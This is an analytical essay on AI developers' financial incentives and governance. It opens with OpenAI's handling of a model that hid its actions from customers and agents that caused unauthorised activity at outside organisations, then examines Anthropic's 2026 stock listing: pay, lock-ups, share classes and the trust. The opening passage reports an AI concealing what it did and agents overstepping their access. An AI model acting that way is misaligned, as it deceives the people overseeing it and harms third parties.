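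GPT-6.1 Astra was a danger to its potential customers. A business that lets an agent use its computers needs to know what the agent did, and a model that hides this is a bad product. OpenAI could have cancelled the release for that reason alone, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company would handle a model that served its customers well and endangered only other people.

The training pauses are a better sign of concern for outsiders, because customers don't use a half-trained model and OpenAI's agents had harmed other organisations. UA.News reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity. But after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company also had to worry about lawsuits and how another incident would look. It resumed training with new safeguards before it had found every weakness. METR and Redwood Research said on 23 October that they had identified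 several more in its internal systems. A company that put caution first would probably have waited for them to finish.

Existing regulation explains less of what companies did. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the safety framework it published, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Fear of stricter laws may have mattered more, since every new incident strengthens the case for them, but a company can make such laws less likely either by avoiding incidents or by lobbying.

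The planned stock listings could have encouraged either a quick release or caution. A company about to sell shares wants a new model to show investors, but it also wants to avoid a disaster in the weeks before the sale. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to warn investors about a model that had failed its honesty tests. The listings are therefore a poor explanation on their own, because they could equally have explained a rushed release.

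Reputation seems to deserve the most weight as an explanation for the pauses, if it includes keeping customers, avoiding lawsuits and not giving politicians a reason to act. It fits both the pauses and their short length. Some of the people involved were surely worried about the danger itself, but pausing also served the company's interests, so these cases don't show which motive led to the pauses. Outsiders also hear mainly about the pauses that companies announce, and would usually not know if executives had considered others and decided against them.

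The pauses show that people with equity don't always push ahead. This is consistent with the release example, in which even a stockholder who ignores everyone else's losses turns down a 20% chance of disaster. A stricter test would be a long and expensive delay that protected only people outside the company, and neither developer has made one. Dario Amodei argued in September that the industry should slow down, but on thezvi's reading of the draft prospectus, Anthropic committed to only the embedded evaluators on its own and would do the rest only if its rivals did the same. It also told investors that it would lose to those rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself.

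## Anthropic's 2026 stock listing: staff wealth, votes and charitable pledges

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, and trading began on the 19th. The prospectus it had to publish beforehand made public how it pays its executives, when its staff may sell their stock and who can remove its directors. It also shows how the founders, who left OpenAI worried about commercial pressure, dealt with that pressure at their own company.

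At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) puts the figure at $1.5 trillion, including employees' options, unvested stock units and shares set aside for future grants.

### Executive pay in 2025

The table shows what three executives received, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

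| | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | $0 |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | $0 |
| Other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

Most of the Amodeis' "other" pay went on personal security. Dario Amodei's total pay was in the middle of the range for heads of large technology companies (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, 2026).

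The table values stock awards at the time of the grant, and the share price has risen since. Amodei's 2025 awards were 1,717,000 stock units and 992,500 options with an exercise price of $2.38. At $83 a share they are worth about $222 million, nearly 17 times the amount in the table. That is about 1% of the value of his holding at the end of September, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists as 245 million shares. A 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by about $200 million, so a year's pay hardly affects his incentives.

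Rao got no new equity in 2025, but he received 14 million options at $1.30 when he joined in 2024. Those options are worth more than $1.1 billion before tax at the offer price.

The restricted stock units that Anthropic gave these executives vest only if they stay and the listing goes ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). Neither condition concerns safety, and the second gave them a reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing, such as a long pause in training. The amount at stake was small compared with the stock Amodei already owned, but a similar condition could matter a great deal to an employee who has only unvested units.

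In October, Anthropic also agreed to pay its co-founders up to two years' salary, and Rao one year's, if they lose their jobs in certain circumstances. Some of their equity would also vest early, which could be worth far more than the salary payments. Rao's salary is $1.25 million. On his original vesting schedule, he still had about 5 million unvested options in November, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. The executives already have a version of the extra vesting that could protect dismissed whistleblowers.

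### Options that behave like stock

On 30 September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports that they could buy shares for an average of $2.91 each. Freedom Bunker counts 1.77 billion of these options, which would make the gains about $142 billion at the offer price.

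These options behave much like shares, as did the old option with a $10 exercise price in the earlier comparison. At a share price of $83, exercising one would bring in $80.09. If the share price halved, exercising it would bring in $38.59, a loss of 52%, compared with 50% for an ordinary share.

In the release example, a stockholder accepts up to a 16.7% chance of disaster. The holder of one of these old options accepts up to 17.2%, because success adds $16.60 to the option's value and disaster removes $80.09. Anthropic's longest-serving staff can lose nearly everything their equity is worth, so the usual worry that option holders share in the gains but not the losses hardly applies to them. They still have no financial reason to count the harm to people outside the company.

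Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how the wealth is divided. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated before the offer price was set that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million of equity. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each have at least $1 million of vested equity before tax. The two estimates are compatible because they use different thresholds and Sacra counted only vested equity. Both rely on models of when employees joined and how much equity they were granted, and Reuters couldn't verify either.

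Hill's figure of 598 people with at least $100 million each is possible, but only if Hill's assumptions about early grants are close to correct. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and anyone who joined later would have needed a very large grant to reach $100 million. At the offer price, 598 people with at least that much in options would together hold at least 750 million options, more than 40% of the total.

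The size of an employee's stake is a poor guide to their influence over risk, because early employees did well whatever their job. Options granted up to the end of 2023 and still outstanding then had an average exercise price of 52 cents. An assistant who received 20,000 of them would have gained about $1.65 million at the offer price without ever making a decision about a model. A senior safety researcher who joined in the summer of 2026 may have far less. By then, Anthropic's board was valuing new stock units at about $64 each, according to figures in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

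### When staff can sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35% once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, early next year. After that, most will have to schedule their sales in advance, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains.

The effect of these dates on an employee's time horizon depends on when a flaw in their work comes to light. Suppose an employee helped approve a model just before the listing, and the model's success has already raised the share price by 20%. If a hidden flaw later wipes out the company, the employee loses only the shares they haven't yet sold. The table applies the release example to someone who sells some shares as soon as the rules allow and later schedules the sale of the rest.

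| When the flaw becomes public | Stock already sold at the higher price | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | 0% | 16.7% |
| Between the first day and the 2026 results | 10% | 18.5% |
| Soon after the second sale | 45% | 30.3% |
| After scheduled sales of another 45% | 90% | no limit |

In the last row, the employee comes out ahead even after a disaster, because the extra 20% on the stock they sold is worth more than their remaining stock. The first-day rule therefore changes little, but the second rule nearly doubles the risk worth taking.

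The scheduled sales use 10b5-1 plans, a US legal arrangement in which an employee fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Employees can set up a plan only during a five-day period around each quarter's results. The law requires them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic makes many of them wait 60. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers.

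Someone who discovers a flaw in March would therefore have to wait until about May to set up a plan and until July to sell, and the law protects the plan only if they had no important inside information when they made it. These rules make it hard for employees to escape the consequences of a flaw they know about, but do much less about a flaw nobody has found yet. An employee who schedules the sale of 10% of their original holding every quarter will have sold most of it within two years, so a weakness that takes that long to surface will cost them little. Steady selling gives them a short horizon even if they foresee no problem, as it did for the Lehman executives who sold for years.

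The plans may have another benefit. Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees on their finances, told Business Insider that they make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff. A failed safety test can move a listed company's share price, so managers who fear insider trading would be tempted to tell as few people as possible. If staff can't trade on what they hear, the company has less reason to hide the result from them.

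Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million, or 1.4% of their stock, and can't sell most of the rest for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). That is longer than staff must wait for their first two sales, but some flaws take more than a year to appear.

### Rich enough to object?

Selling stock before a decision leaves a person with less to gain from a risk, but the cash makes their other losses easier to bear. The two effects can nearly cancel out. In the earlier formula, an employee with $10 million of stock and $6 million of other possible losses accepts up to an 11.1% chance of disaster. If they sell 45% of their stock before the next release is up for approval, the limit falls to 8.7%. If the $4.5 million in cash then reduces their other losses to $4 million, the limit rises to 10.4%.

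Cash probably does more for people who want to object or leave. An objection that costs $600,000 on average, as in the earlier example, would frighten someone with $200,000 in savings much more than someone with $4.5 million. Jacob Coxon's OpenAI equity may have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic stock. A newcomer with rent to pay and no vested stock would have found the same decision harder.

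Anthropic's staff still have a financial reason to stay after the listing, because they hold a lot of unvested equity. On 30 September, about $46 billion of the option gains had not vested, which would be about $55 billion at the offer price. Freedom Bunker's count of 1.07 billion unvested stock units would add $89 billion. The total of $144 billion averages $27 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Some of the units may have vested with the listing, and a few people surely hold a large part of the total, so most staff would give up much less than the average by leaving, though still a lot of money.

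Before the listing, in 2025, Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares back to it, up to $2 million each, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the sellers in another sale in April 2026, at $25.91 a share. Stock sold for $2 million in 2025, at about $5.61 a share, would have been worth nearly $30 million at the listing. Employees who know this may be slower to sell now, even if selling would leave them freer to speak.

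It is too early to know whether the new money has made staff more independent. The second sale, in early 2027, will be a better test than the first day of trading, when staff could sell only a tenth of their stock. Even then, a rise in resignations would be hard to interpret, because someone who leaves with $20 million may be protesting or may no longer need a job. The reasons people give for leaving, and whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than others, would be more informative than the number of resignations.

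### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has separated voting power from financial stakes to an unusual degree. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's close reading of the draft prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
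| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Four of the seven founders can usually decide how to cast it. Together, the founders own only roughly 13% of the company, worth about $141 billion at the offer price.

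They can also keep that control after selling nearly all their stock. Mint (2026) reports that a founder loses the right to help direct the Class F share only after selling or giving away 98% of what they owned at the listing. For Dario Amodei, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million. This rule weakens the link between his vote and his wealth, which should make it easier for him to vote for an expensive delay. But a founder with that little stock would also lose far less than today if a reckless decision ruined the company.

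If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes of the Class A stockholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no. But if one leaves and the other six split evenly over whether safety is worth a large financial loss, people who bought the shares as an investment would decide. The arrangement can end 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row.

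The trust is the part of the structure designed to be free of financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" trustees, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed yearly fee. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to do it.

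Those directors do receive stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that under a policy adopted in September, each outside director will get $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock a year from the 2027 annual meeting. So the disinterested trustees choose people whom Anthropic pays mostly in its shares. The sum is too small to sway Reed Hastings, the lead independent director and billionaire co-founder of Netflix. But paying directors entirely in cash would cost Anthropic almost nothing more, and would remove this conflict of interest for members of the board's safety and risk committee.

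KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that oversees nominations to the board. A Nasdaq rule would normally require the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust has the power to elect most directors. That power, which was meant to keep the board independent of investors, has therefore also given Amodei a larger role in choosing directors.

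### Overruling the trust

The trust's power has always had limits. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the majority required would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

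By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees acting together can overrule it under the new structure. He also writes that employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. NDTV Profit confirms that Class E shares carry votes on limited matters but doesn't mention pledges, so his account is the only source for the link. If he is right, an employee who has pledged 90,000 shares has about nine times as many of these votes as one who has pledged 10,000, and an employee who has pledged nothing has almost none.

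That would be a sensible way to choose voters if the aim is to keep personal greed out of the decision, because it favours people who have promised to give their gains away and gives little say to anyone who joined for the money. But it also favours early employees, who own the most stock and may be the most loyal to the founders. In a dispute between Amodei and the trust, the most powerful voters could be people who have worked for him since 2021.

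OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 suggests that staff may not need votes to influence who runs the company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, afterwards told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. The two companies' legal structures are very different, but employees who threaten to leave together have power under any structure, and Anthropic's selling rules could give them all a reason to use it at the same time. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists up to 1.7 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, that staff and other holders may be able to sell on a single day shortly after the 2026 results. If the trust replaced directors to remove Amodei a week before that day, many employees would fear for their money, as OpenAI's staff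 did when their tender offer was in doubt.

But Anthropic's staff could still sell their shares on the public market, though perhaps at a lower price, whereas OpenAI's staff could have lost their only buyer. The later release dates are also spread over many months, so the pressure should ease over time.

### Giving the stock away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledges aren't binding. At the offer price, 80% of their combined holdings would be worth about $113 billion, and giving that away would leave each founder with around $4 billion.

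Anthropic also matches stock that employees donate to charity. For those whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later, it donates one non-voting share for every share they give, according to Protos. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match the stock that employees donated in August. At the offer price, an employee who donated 10,000 shares under this plan would give up $830,000, and the charity would receive $1.66 million.

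Whether a pledge makes someone care less about the share price depends on how much they value the charity's money. For example, the employee described earlier, with $10 million of stock and $6 million of other possible losses, might pledge 80% of the stock and have Anthropic match the full pledge.

| | What the stock is worth to them | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $10 million | 11.1% |
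| Pledge, but they don't care about the charity's money | $2 million | 4.8% |
| Pledge, and $1 for the charity is worth 50 cents to them | $10 million | 11.1% |
| Pledge, and $1 for the charity is worth $1 to them | $18 million | 13.0% |

Someone who doesn't care about the charity is unlikely to make a large pledge. Most people who do pledge probably still have a motive to raise the share price, and the matching may strengthen it.

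The effect could be larger for the founders. A person with $4 billion has little use for another $4 billion, but a malaria charity could treat many more people with it. A pledge therefore gives someone who already has everything they want a reason to keep pursuing a higher share price. It could also make a risk easier for them to justify, because an executive who would be ashamed to endanger strangers to buy a yacht may be less ashamed to do it to fund a children's hospital.

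A founder who plans to spend the money on preventing AI disasters has a further reason not to cause one. A pledge to give later leaves the donor dependent on the share price until then. If a charity receives the stock now and sells it, the gift no longer depends on what Anthropic does next. Employees who want to give without distorting their judgement would therefore do better to donate early to a charity that will sell quickly.

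Anthropic's own giving depends on its share price. It has issued about 847 million shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit subsidiary that it owns. Each time the price rises by a further 50%, the board can add up to another 2%, Mint reports. From $83, the first 50% rise would take the price to $124.50. The arrangement lets the public share in the company's success, but it also gives the people who run the company a generous-sounding reason to grow faster. If the board tied the extra shares to an independent judgement of the company's safety record, they would encourage caution instead.

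### Altman's delay and Musk's target

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also due to list in 2026, but that Sam Altman said it had put off the listing to deal with safety concerns. If that was the reason, OpenAI was cautious even though the delay makes its staff keep waiting for tender offers to turn stock into cash. The delay also leaves many of them holding more stock for longer, so they would lose more money if a flaw surfaced in the meantime. Anthropic wasn't necessarily careless to go ahead, since a company can list its shares without releasing a new model.

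By contrast, SpaceX, which owns xAI, paid Elon Musk $54,080 in 2025. It has promised him restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, so its value would have to more than quadruple.

Taken alone, this award is far more convex than Anthropic's old options. It pays nothing at $7.4 trillion, so a safe plan that was certain to triple the company's value would earn its holder nothing from the award, whereas a gamble with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of ruin might earn him something. But Musk already owns stock that would lose value if the gamble failed, and the prospect of that loss should restrain him much as it restrains Amodei. The award also has the Mars condition, so a successful AI model alone couldn't earn it for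 him.

The award's extra votes are more worrying than its money. SpaceX's listing had already concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and his control will grow if he meets the targets. Amodei has one of the seven votes on the Class F share, and a rise in Anthropic's stock price won't give him more. If he wanted to release a model that worried his co-founders, four of them could vote together against him on any matter that reached the stockholders. But the board and the executives decide on releases, so such a vote could come too late.
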